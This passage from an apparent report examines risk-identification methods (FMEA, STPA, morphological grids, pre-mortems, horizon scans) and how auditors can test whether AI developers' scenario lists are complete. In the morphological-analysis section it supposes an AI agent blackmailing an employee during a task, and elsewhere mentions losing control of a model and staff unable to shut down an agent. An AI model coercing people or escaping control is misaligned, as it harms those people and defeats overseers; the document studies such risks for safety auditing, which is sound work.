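Some of the unmatched risks were serious. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to twelve of the risks it marked for further analysis, and none had a full match on the SWIFT list. Seven had no match at all, including recording the wrong dose and losing track of patients who miss appointments. Yet nine of the ten participants believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, which suggests that a team's confidence in its own list is poor evidence of coverage.

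The study has several confounds, and they don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. The HFMEA workshop lasted six hours, including half an hour for lunch, while the SWIFT workshop lasted two. With more time, the SWIFT team might have found more of the HFMEA team's risks. But the facilitators ran SWIFT first and could have carried ideas into the HFMEA session, which would make the lists more alike, as would the shared diagram. With only one team per method, the researchers also could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. Potts and colleagues also used the overlap to estimate how many risks both teams had missed, which requires further assumptions.

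An earlier trial suggests that differences between the people doing the analysis can account for much of the disagreement, even when they use the same method. Two teams from two English teaching hospitals used ordinary FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures, about a third of each list, were on both.

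In a trial at a hospital pharmacy in Sri Lanka, two teams' lists overlapped more than the English teams' lists did. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, report that 69 of the 90 failures on the lists were common to both. Their results table gives a lower figure, with both teams finding 24 of the 42 distinct failures (57%). Counted the same way, the English teams shared 17 of 83 (20%).

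Anjalee and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that FMEA is reliable, but it may owe more to the teams' similarity. All thirteen participants were pharmacists in the same department, the team members had attended a workshop on medication safety five months earlier, and the same researcher facilitated every meeting. No doctor, nurse or patient took part. Differences between two lists of credible risks show that at least one is incomplete, but matching lists can still both omit risks that a nurse would have noticed.

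Net-HARMS is a method for finding risks across a whole work system, including those that emerge when tasks affect one another. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' Net-HARMS results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' work. This is a reason for an auditor to ask several people to write separate lists and to keep every credible entry, instead of having a group agree on one list.

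Two of the three authors had developed the expert analysis, with review by other specialists, so the scores partly measure agreement with the method's own researchers. The expert list also had gaps. A specialist examined the participants' "false alarms", which were entries absent from the expert analysis, and some looked like credible risks. An auditor who treats an expert list as the answer key could therefore mark people down for identifying credible risks that the experts missed.

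### What both teams missed

Comparing two lists can't reveal a risk that is missing from both, but incident records sometimes can. The warfarin service had already investigated several critical incidents, interviewed staff and kept minutes of its governance board. These sources pointed to communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem. Both workshops largely missed it. Their shared diagram covered only tasks the service controlled, whereas the most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between services.

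Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic took blood samples. The HFMEA team did discuss how well patients understood their treatment, but left this risk off the final list because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

The two English hospital teams had a similar gap in their lists. They identified 83 distinct failures between them but left out the kind that staff reported most often, doses that patients never received. Shebl and colleagues searched three years of incident reports for problems with the same antibiotics and found 22 that met their criteria. Thirteen (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed, and seven of the other nine were missed doses.

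The 59% is a rough figure, because it comes from only 22 incidents and depends on what staff choose to report. The teams' flowcharts showed the steps that staff carry out, which may have made it easy to overlook a skipped step. A standard prompt could still have exposed the omission. A HAZOP team would have considered "no dose", and an STPA team would have asked what happens if nobody gives the drug.

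### Adapting the methods to AI

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose using fault and event trees, FMEA and STPA for advanced AI. They find that published AI scenarios are not yet comprehensive, because most concentrate on a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and the scenarios don't usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

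It is hard to decide how to divide an AI system into parts to examine. Engineers can list the pumps and valves in a chemical plant, but a large AI model is the product of training, and its internal parts don't correspond neatly to functions. Analysts can instead divide up the model's characteristics, or analyse the organisation and software around the model.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, divide up the characteristics, which they call aspects. Three of their four categories describe the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its "affordances", such as access to the internet. The fourth covers the areas where harm can occur, from individuals to the biosphere. Assessors go through the aspects one at a time, and for each they consider three things:

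- what harm would become possible if this aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same;
- whether harm could come from the system doing something well, doing it badly, or a mixture of the two;
- how the aspect could combine with another to create or worsen a risk.

The second item corrects a weakness of FMEA, because an AI model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack has done what the user asked, so it hasn't failed in the engineering sense. Assessors then use tools such as event trees to trace each risk forwards from the system to the harm, and tools such as fault trees to trace it backwards from the harm. A harm they can reach only by working backwards suggests a gap in the forward search.

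Wisakanto and colleagues describe their method as a structured way of sampling the ways in which AI might cause harm. They say that nobody could list them all, and they don't claim that their result is complete. The upper levels of their classification are meant to cover hazards broadly, but the individual hazards at the bottom are examples that assessors must add to. They warn that assessors may stick too closely to these examples. The method has no general stopping rule, so assessors decide when they have sampled an aspect sufficiently and write down why.

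The final report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, so leaving out the worst scenario can make a dangerous system look acceptable, even though leaving out a minor one doesn't change the rating. Expert reviewers liked that the method breaks complex scenarios into steps and works in both directions. This is evidence that specialists find the method sensible, but Wisakanto and colleagues leave measuring its hazard coverage to future studies.

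Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside a company, analysing the organisation and software around the model. This revealed possible causes of harm ranging from software bugs to security staff who lacked the authority to order a shutdown. A team that tested only the model would probably have missed the staff's lack of authority.

The demonstration didn't test coverage either. The sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so finding additional causes was an easy standard to meet. Mylius followed only one hazard in detail and accepts that other systematic methods might have found similar causes. More importantly for an auditor, the list of hazards came from a threat model that the analysis assumed already existed. STPA can find many routes to a listed hazard, but it is less likely to reveal that the list lacks a whole category of hazards.

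In support of STPA, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. This is good evidence that the method finds real problems with modest effort. To measure coverage, we would also need to know the total number of major incidents, including those the analysis would have missed.

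Mylius recommends that AI developers run a pilot of their own. One or two people would apply STPA to a single threat model, compare their results with the company's existing list, and record the cost and the new scenarios. The pilot would be more informative if they also counted the scenarios on the existing list that STPA missed, since a company might otherwise replace one incomplete list with another. STPA's fixed sub-tasks would also make it easier to hand some of the work to language models.

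Coverage figures do exist for a narrower list of AI risks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) classifies security risks for filters that screen the inputs and outputs of AI agents. It compares its classification with three guidelines from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. The classification covers 8 of 10 items in one guideline (80%), 6 of 10 in another (60%) and 8 of 17 in the third (47%), so its measured coverage depends on which guideline is used. Some of the gaps are deliberate, because the filters deal with single exchanges. The check is also not independent, because the classification draws on OWASP's own publications.

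### Complete relative to a description

Mylius argues that without a systematic method nobody can be highly certain that an analysis has found every significant risk. The underlying point is sound. If an STPA diagram contains 30 commands, the analysts have 120 questions to answer, and a reviewer can see which ones they left blank. A reviewer can't check the minutes of a brainstorming session this way. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981), a study of risk analysis at a chemical plant, Taylor similarly wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate.

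An analysis with no blanks may still be incomplete, even relative to the team's description of the system. The procedure guarantees that the team has asked every question the prompts generate from that description, but people still have to answer them. The two teams at the warfarin service worked through the same diagram and gave mostly different answers.

Inexperience and lack of time may explain some of what the teams missed. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time, and longer workshops would probably have found more hazards. But spending longer on the diagram would not have led the teams to ask about family doctors, because the diagram ended at the boundary of the service. An AI developer's diagram may likewise end at its own staff and software, leaving out the customers who connect the model to other systems.

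An auditor should therefore examine the description before the list, checking who drew it, what it leaves out, and whether it still matches the product. Potts and colleagues suggest recording every issue outside the scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. At the warfarin service, such a record would have preserved the concern about patients' understanding. Extra effort also seems better spent on a second description, drawn by different people, than on another pass through the first. The service's earlier interviews and incident reviews revealed the communication problem because they did not depend on the diagram.

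Even a good description of an AI system leaves assessors with many combinations of its aspects to consider. If they divide the system into 20 aspects, they can examine all 190 pairs, though this is laborious. There are 1,140 ways to choose three aspects, and Wisakanto and colleagues advise against working through them all. For these larger combinations, they recommend relying on known threats and whatever the assessors can think of.

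## Enumerating combinations with morphological analysis

Assessors who rely on known threats and their own ideas are likely to miss unfamiliar combinations. In morphological analysis, analysts choose the dimensions of a problem, list the possible values of each in a grid, and rule out pairs of values that cannot occur together. They keep every combination that contains no such pair, even if it seems odd.

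Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, promoted the method from the 1940s until 1974 and applied it to subjects as different as jet engines and the law of space travel. According to Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, Zwicky called it "totality research" because it aimed to derive every solution to a problem. Zwicky worked by hand, but in the 1990s the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where Ritchey was a research director, developed software for larger grids.

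One of the agency's projects concerned the future of Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War. Its grid had ten dimensions and more than 500,000 combinations. One dimension was where to build shelters and another was the aim of the policy. "Only the largest cities" conflicts with "everyone gets the same quality of shelter", so the analysts could drop every combination that contained both.

### A grid with 1,024 combinations

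Suppose an auditor wants to list the ways AI could contribute to a disaster in an essential service. The auditor chooses five dimensions with four values each.

| Actor (who intends the harm) | Access to AI | Target | Pathway | State of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Public AI service | Hospitals | Break-in to computers | Prepared |
| Criminal group | Openly released model | Electricity supply | Deception of staff | Short of staff |
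| Government | Stolen model | Banks | Blackmail of staff | Busy with another emergency |
| No human | Developer's internal systems | Water supply | Accidental error | Unaware of the harm |

One value from each column makes a combination. For example, a criminal group uses a stolen model to deceive staff at an electricity company while the responders are busy with another emergency. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations.

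The auditor can judge pairs of values instead of reading all 1,024 combinations. Five columns form ten pairs, each containing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to judge. At two minutes each, that takes a little over five hours, compared with 34 hours for the combinations. The saving is greater for larger grids. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) calculates that a grid with nine dimensions of four values has 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs of values.

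For example, the auditor rules out the pair "criminal group" and "accidental error" because the first column shows who intends the harm, and an intended harm isn't an accident. This removes all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations that contain both values, since each of the other three columns can take any of four values. For the same reason, the auditor rules out pairing "accidental error" with "lone individual" or with "government". Together, the three judgements remove 192 combinations and leave 832.

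Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% of combinations survive in most grids, which would be roughly 10 to 100 here. More tend to survive in studies of the distant future, because analysts can seldom exclude much with confidence. The same should be true of a new technology, so the method shortens the list least when analysts know the least about the subject. If a developer's grid for its next AI model shrank from 1,024 combinations to ten, an auditor should find out which judgements excluded the rest.

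The remaining combinations are only outlines of scenarios. Somebody still has to work out a chain of events that would connect the values in each combination, and may find that there isn't one.

### How a wrong judgement deletes scenarios

Suppose the auditor also rules out "no human" with "blackmail of staff", because blackmail needs a blackmailer. This exclusion is mistaken, though it looks as logical as the previous ones, because an AI agent might threaten an employee while pursuing a task that nobody meant to be harmful. The mistake deletes 64 combinations, and nothing in the final list shows that they were removed. Wrongly keeping a pair does much less harm, because the resulting combinations stay on the list, where somebody can notice that they make no sense.

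Even a low rate of wrongly rejected pairs can eliminate many possible combinations. Each combination in the example contains ten pairs, and the analysts keep it only if they accept all ten. If they wrongly reject 5% of the possible pairs at random, they have a 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 60%, of keeping any given possible combination, so they would lose about 40% of them.

| Dimensions | Pairs in each combination | Possible combinations lost if analysts wrongly reject 1% of pairs | Lost if they wrongly reject 5% |
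|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 9 | 36 | 30% | 84% |

Real errors are unlikely to be random, so these figures are only an illustration. They do show that adding dimensions to be thorough also makes the results more sensitive to bad judgements.

Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for rejecting a pair: it is a contradiction in terms, it conflicts with what we know of the world, or it is unacceptable for practical or ethical reasons. Planners can use the third ground because they are choosing a policy, but it should not be used to rule out catastrophes, since an attacker may do what the analysts find unacceptable. The second ground also needs care, because analysts may treat "highly improbable" as "impossible", and many catastrophes are improbable. Ritchey's scoring keeps far-fetched but possible pairs on the list by giving them a middle mark. Ritchey (2022), in a later overview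 also titled *General Morphological Analysis*, advises analysts to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible or "just plain weird".

Another common mistake is to see a direct conflict between two dimensions that affect each other only through a third. For example, "lone individual" and "stolen model" are compatible even though few individuals could steal a model, because somebody else could steal it and pass it on. Analysts should therefore ask whether any combination could contain both values, even if the two rarely go together.

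Ritchey recommends writing down the reason for each judgement immediately, unless the reason is obvious. An auditor can then read a few dozen rejected pairs instead of hundreds of deleted combinations. Ritchey has also given the same grid to different groups and compared their judgements. An auditor could do the same with two groups and restore any pair that either group considered possible.

### What the grid leaves out

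The method guarantees that analysts have considered every combination in the grid, at least by checking its pairs of values, but not that the grid includes every relevant value or dimension. If the auditor forgot a fifth type of actor, such as a terrorist organisation, the grid is missing 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations.

A missing dimension is harder to notice because every combination looks complete without it. The example grid has no column for how widely the harm spreads. So an AI error at one hospital and the same error at every hospital on the same day count as one combination, although only the second is likely to be a catastrophe.

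Judging whether pairs of values are compatible can reveal faults in the dimensions. Ritchey calls this step a "garbage detector", because a group can't judge a pair until it agrees on what both values mean. The step exposes vague dimensions more reliably than missing ones.

Ritchey's software also requires an extra value, such as "none of the above", when a value in one dimension conflicts with every value in another. An auditor could go further and add "other" to every column. The grid would then have 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, of which 2,101 contain at least one "other". Nobody can analyse a scenario made of "others", and the count doesn't measure how likely they are. But the extra value, like Kaplan and Garrick's last row, prompts reviewers to ask who else might attack or what else might fail.

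### Building scenarios from lists of factors

Specialists in nuclear waste also build scenarios by combining factors, and they have put decades of work into listing those factors. They divide the factors into features (such as the type of rock), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as corrosion). The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List for the Deep Geological Disposal* (2019) has 268 entries, including group headings. Its five main groups cover external factors, the waste package, the repository, the surrounding rock and the living environment. National waste organisations write their own lists for particular sites and often match them to the international one to show that their own lists are complete.

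Matching lists can reveal a factor that a national team forgot, but the lists depend on one another, as the entries in catalogues of AI risks do. National teams typically start from an international list, as Kuhlman, Bartol and colleagues explain in *Scenario Development in Safety Assessment*. The Nuclear Energy Agency in turn revises the international list by reading national ones. For its 2024 edition, for example, it reviewed a Swedish catalogue.

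The lists can also go out of date. When the Agency surveyed its members in 2010, many waste organisations were concerned that the 2000 edition no longer reflected recent experience. The next public edition came out in 2019. A similar list for AI would need to be revised much more often.

Each team then screens out factors that don't matter at its site. According to Kuhlman and colleagues, teams usually exclude a factor because it is very unlikely, has small consequences, or is outside the scope set by regulations. Teams may also leave out a complicated process that could only make the repository safer. A reviewer can ask for the reason behind each exclusion and check it, but the reasons may rest on broad assumptions. For example, analysts often assume that the future will look like the present, so they don't consider whether microbes might evolve to destroy the repository's barriers. The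 equivalent assumption about AI, that attackers will keep using today's methods, would be much harder to defend.

Screening can affect the final set more than any later step. *Review of Scenario Selection Approaches for Performance Assessment of High-Level Waste Repositories* (Bonano and Baca, 1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a widely used method from Sandia National Laboratories. The method treats each event or process as either happening or not, so *n* of them make 2ⁿ combinations. In an early exercise on the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Commission's staff considered 20 events and processes, enough for more than a million combinations. They screened out all but two, a wetter climate and drilling by people, which left four classes of scenario.

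In the next phase, the staff combined four factors: a wetter climate, drilling, earthquakes and volcanic activity. These made 16 classes, and the staff kept the four with an estimated probability above 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years. All four included earthquakes, which had appeared in none of the classes from the first phase. In that phase, the staff had relied on what they then knew about the site and had not estimated probabilities. Checking only whether they had correctly combined the two factors they had kept would not have revealed that earthquakes were missing.

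### Different methods produce different sets

Bonano and Baca concluded that there was no single accepted way to construct scenarios and that sets from different approaches could be hard to reconcile. They considered this a particular problem when a repository's developer and its regulator use different methods. At Yucca Mountain, the Commission's staff treated volcanic activity as a single factor that either occurred or didn't. Researchers studying the site for the Department of Energy, which was developing the repository, divided volcanic activity into 69 scenarios. Proponents of that approach believed its results could be translated into the terms of the Sandia method, but nobody had shown this in practice.

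The review compared how national programmes worked. It did not have several teams analyse the same site, so it can't show how much of a typical set depends on the method. It also called completeness an open issue for which nobody had developed a dedicated method. One suggested check was to supplement the list of factors by working backwards from a failure, such as a leaking shaft seal. According to Kuhlman and colleagues, almost all national programmes now combine the two approaches.

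Sweden's waste company and its regulator approached reconciliation differently. They examined a common framework but planned to select their scenarios separately, so that they could later discuss the scenarios instead of the methods. An AI developer and its auditor could do the same, but a shared framework can leave both sets of scenarios with the same gaps, as the shared diagram did at the warfarin service. It would be safer for the auditor to choose dimensions alone before agreeing on a common grid with the developer.

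### Choosing a few scenarios from many

Even 100 surviving combinations are usually too many to study in depth. Ten of the fourteen repository assessments that Tosoni and colleagues reviewed relied on a small number of scenarios chosen by experts. Finland's nuclear regulator remarked that one of the ten assessments, for the Olkiluoto repository, might not be fully comprehensive. The other four assessments drew large random samples of possible futures. With random sampling, analysts don't have to choose the scenarios themselves, but they must first assign probabilities to the factors, and for AI they often have little basis for doing so.

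Without probabilities, analysts can at least choose scenarios that cover every pair of values. Each combination in the example grid contains ten pairs, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 scenarios. Exactly 16 are enough if they are arranged so that each pair appears once, although the arrangement has to change if the analysts have ruled some pairs out. These 16 scenarios miss most of the larger combinations, including 480 of the 640 possible sets of three values. They would probably miss a disaster that requires a stolen model, an attack on the water supply and responders who are already busy.

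Several proposals for AI similarly divide risks along dimensions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends that assessors go through every category of a system's operating conditions, including those that don't seem risky, and consider how the categories could interact to cause harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Chin that uses seven dimensions, including intent and reach. If each dimension had only four values, there would be 16,384 combinations.

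Murray and colleagues use three dimensions in their cyberattack example: actor, target and vector (the type of attack). These give 560 combinations. The actors range from amateurs to the most capable states, and the targets include health care, finance and defence. The researchers first remove unrealistic combinations and favour those with historical precedents, but include a few novel features for variety. They then look for scenarios in which AI would make attackers more capable, allow more attacks, or make a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the selection.

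This procedure suits their aim of estimating what AI adds to a historical baseline, but is less suitable for finding missing catastrophes. Their example of an unrealistic combination is amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. That may be unrealistic without AI, but a sufficiently capable model could make it realistic. The later search for new kinds of attack might have found this combination, but the analysts have already removed it by then. An auditor should ask them to look for what AI makes newly possible before they discard anything as implausible.

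Analysts also need to be clear about what each chosen scenario represents. Suppose each of the 560 combinations has an expected damage of $1 million a year. If the analysts model ten and add up the results, they report $10 million when the true total is $560 million. They can avoid this by letting each scenario stand for a group of similar combinations and estimating how often anything in that group happens. This works only if they assign every combination to a group. An auditor can ask for the assignments and look for combinations that have no group, since the total leaves them out.

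## Looking beyond the list with pre-mortems and horizon scanning

Structured hazard identification starts from a description of the system, and morphological analysis starts from a grid, so both tend to miss whatever the description or the grid leaves out. Pre-mortems and horizon scans don't require a description or a grid. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. In a horizon scan, a panel gathers early signs of developments that few people in its field have noticed.

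### How a pre-mortem works

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the method to managers in a short magazine article. A session has five steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, without conferring. They should include the reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
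4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the group has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein gives two reasons why a pre-mortem should work better than asking what might go wrong. People hesitate to criticise a plan that their colleagues are committed to, and announcing that the plan has failed makes criticism their task. People are also supposedly better at explaining an event when they assume it has already happened, an effect called prospective hindsight.

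In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kick-off meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already created a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room knew about both the problem and the solution, so nobody had to imagine anything new. Staff at an AI developer may likewise know of dangers that the company's framework omits, and a pre-mortem is an easy way to get them to speak up. Finding a catastrophe that nobody on the team has considered is much harder.

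To check a scenario set, the leader would have to announce instead that the company's model has caused a catastrophe that was not on the company's list. Otherwise people may spend the session explaining failures the list already covers. The experiments described below tested plans and predictions, so their results may not carry over to this version.

### The 30% claim

Advocates often say that pre-mortems make people 30% better at identifying risks. The figure comes from Klein's article, where he wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%" and credited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

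That study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, counted the reasons participants gave for an event but did not assess their quality, as the online guide *The premortem* points out. Participants who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than those who imagined that it might happen. These results don't support the word "correctly".

Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons would list thirteen. The extra three might be new causes or three wordings of the same one, such as "we ran out of money." EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by a group of US Department of Energy contractors, departs even further from the study by citing Klein's article as evidence that the method improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

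### What the experiments measured

Several later experiments measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to *The premortem*, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

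*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss a real one.

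Lowering a team's confidence is useful when the team is overconfident. Nine of the ten people in the warfarin workshops believed they had found the most serious hazards, although each team had missed many that the other found. But a team can also lose confidence by thinking of ten vivid versions of a scenario already on its list. After solving every problem it thought of, a team may feel that no others remain, so the later rise in confidence is another reason for caution.

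Another series of experiments covered both performance and the reasons people gave. In the first, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure and checked their plans with either a pre-mortem or a standard military method. Teams that used the pre-mortem committed fewer fouls, fixated less, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise.

The other two experiments compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people who each assessed their group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. Among 82 people who assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different categories of reason. That difference may matter more to an auditor than the counts, because it suggests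 that asking both questions and merging the answers would cover more than asking either one twice.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) went further and checked people's answers against a real case. *The premortem* explains that they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a fuse to a torpedo so that it would explode near its target instead of on contact. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which serious problems had taken people by surprise. Some teams brainstormed and the others held a pre-mortem. Experts then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used.

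The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both scales, and they were better at identifying the problems missed in the historical case. This is the best evidence that pre-mortems can find new scenarios, because the teams' answers were checked against actual events rather than a panel's opinion. But it is only one case, and 101 people make at most 25 teams. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it was not superior in all of them. Doing better than brainstorming is also a modest standard, since a team that finds two of ten hidden problems does twice as well as a team that finds one but still misses eight.

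Pre-mortems may also draw attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made them more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

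If staff at an AI developer reacted in the same way, their list would have plenty of hackers and hostile governments but few rushed launches or ignored warnings. Teams may behave differently from individuals, though. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams that held pre-mortems early in a year-long game project. The teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons for failure. Most concerned design execution, team communication and the game's complexity, which are largely within a team's control. Surprisingly few teams then simplified their designs, even though most had identified solutions. A facilitator could guard against the bias by asking for separate lists of causes inside and outside the organisation.

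### Thirty-nine pre-mortems at a nuclear site

The Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in the United States, has used pre-mortems since shortly after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG reviewed 39 of them, which lasted about three hours on average. Participants wrote in silence for up to 20 minutes. They identified 11 to 60 risks per session, and 1,232 in total. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

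Project teams later searched for risks again by reviewing activities such as design, permitting and testing one at a time, often with lists of prompts. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' risk registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and 112 (26%) from these later reviews.

The 74% is a share of the 425 risks that one search or the other found, not of all the risks there were to find. If both searches missed another 100 risks, the pre-mortems found 313 of 525, or 60%. Going first also raised the pre-mortems' share, because they were credited with every risk that both searches would have found. If the teams had done the reviews first, the reviews might have had the higher share.

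The pre-mortems missed some serious risks. About 19% of the risks they found were either "high" or "force majeure" (roughly, major events beyond the project's control), and EFCOG reports similar proportions among the later additions. At that rate, the second search added around 20 serious risks. EFCOG suggests that teams found more risks because they knew more about their projects by then, or because the prompts helped. Both explanations are reasons to follow a pre-mortem with a structured method and to repeat the search as a project develops.

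EFCOG also concluded that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but it gives timings only for pre-mortems. Evidence from defence planning is even less formal. Miller, who led an external team that reviewed US military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007, reports that the team held pre-mortems in a couple of dozen reviews and learned something new every time. That is a good reason to hold one, but it is little evidence of how much the sessions missed, since almost any competent search for gaps in an incomplete list will find some.

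### Reverse stress testing

Banks also work backwards from failure, but they define the failure more precisely. In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from the point at which it would fail and looks for scenarios that would take it there, whereas in an ordinary stress test it starts by choosing a severe scenario. This means a bank cannot get a comfortable result from a reverse test simply by choosing a mild scenario. Supervisors in Britain and the European Union expect banks to run both kinds of test.

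Suppose a bank would fail if it lost £4 billion. It has lent £50 billion against property and holds £20 billion of government bonds. If it loses a share *p* of its property loans and a share *g* of the value of its bonds, it fails when

50*p* + 20*g* ≥ 4.

| Loss on property loans | Loss on bonds | Total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | £3.5 billion | Survives |
| 5% | 7.5% | £4 billion | Fails |
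| 8% | 0% | £4 billion | Fails |
| 0% | 20% | £4 billion | Fails |

A bank that ran only the scenario in the first row would report a pass. The reverse test shows that slightly larger losses on bonds would make the bank fail. The bank then has to work out which events could cause each failing combination. The combination in the second row might result from a sharp rise in interest rates, which lowers the value of bonds and makes it harder for property owners to repay their loans.

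The formula covers every combination of *p* and *g*, but it has no term for fraud or for a panic in which depositors withdraw their money. Someone in a pre-mortem could mention the panic, but the discussion would not show how large the withdrawals would have to be to cause failure. The two exercises therefore work well together. Analysts can calculate the point of failure, ask people separately to explain how the organisation reached it, and record the routes they describe in a fault tree.

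An AI developer could start from a loss of $1 billion and work backwards. If an error in its model costs each affected business customer $10,000 a day, the loss reaches $1 billion if the error affects 100,000 businesses for one day, or 10,000 businesses for ten days. This calculation draws attention to errors that hit many customers at once, which the five-column grid of AI disasters could not represent. No agreed formula exists for working backwards from a catastrophe such as losing control of a model, so the exercise becomes a pre-mortem with a more precisely defined failure.

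### How a horizon scan works

A pre-mortem can draw only on what its participants know or can imagine, whereas participants in a horizon scan bring in outside information. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on anticipating biological invasions, defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for weak signals of issues that are absent from current research or at its margins. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for new issues, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signs of issues already identified. An auditor looking for missing scenarios needs exploratory scanning.

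Horizon scanning is easy to confuse with monitoring known risks. *Trouble on the horizon* criticizes many studies of invasive species for using the name "horizon scanning" for near-term monitoring, and adds that a survey of hot topics isn't a horizon scan either. The Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* similarly treats scanning as separate from routine risk monitoring, partly because many of the relevant developments now come from outside economics and finance. By the same standard, an AI developer that tracks new ways around its safeguards is monitoring a known risk.

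One of the best-documented series of horizon scans began because conservationists had overlooked a problem. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. They thought the field could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. Sutherland and colleagues held their first scan in 2009 and have repeated it every year.

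*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the procedure in detail. A panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted an estimated 700 people, and each panellist submitted two to five issues that were ideally new, little known and likely to matter within five to ten years.

| Stage | Issues remaining |
|---|---|
| Panellists submit issues | 96 |
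| Organisers remove six that are out of scope and merge duplicates | 88 |
| Panellists score every issue in private, and the highest-ranked go forward after some adjustments | 35 |
| Panellists discuss each issue at a workshop and score it again | 15 |

The panellists gave each issue between 1 and 1,000 points for its novelty and potential impact. The organisers converted the points into ranks, so a generous scorer had no more influence than a strict one. They also gave out the list in three different orders, because people tire as they go through 88 issues. Before the workshop, each panellist looked into four or five issues that somebody else had submitted. The process is cheap, with an annual budget that Sutherland and Ockendon put at £9,000.

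### Issues that drop out along the way

The organisers rank issues by the median score instead of the mean, to reduce bias. If five panellists rank an issue 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 80th, the mean rank is about 20 but the median is 5, so one sceptic has little effect on its ranking. But the median also discounts a lone expert. If four panellists rank an issue around 70th and the only one who understands it ranks it first, the median stays around 70 and the issue probably never reaches the workshop.

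Panellists can keep a lower-ranked issue by making a strong enough case for it. This is a sensible safeguard, but they don't always use it. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues report in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* that the panel kept no lower-ranked issues that year.

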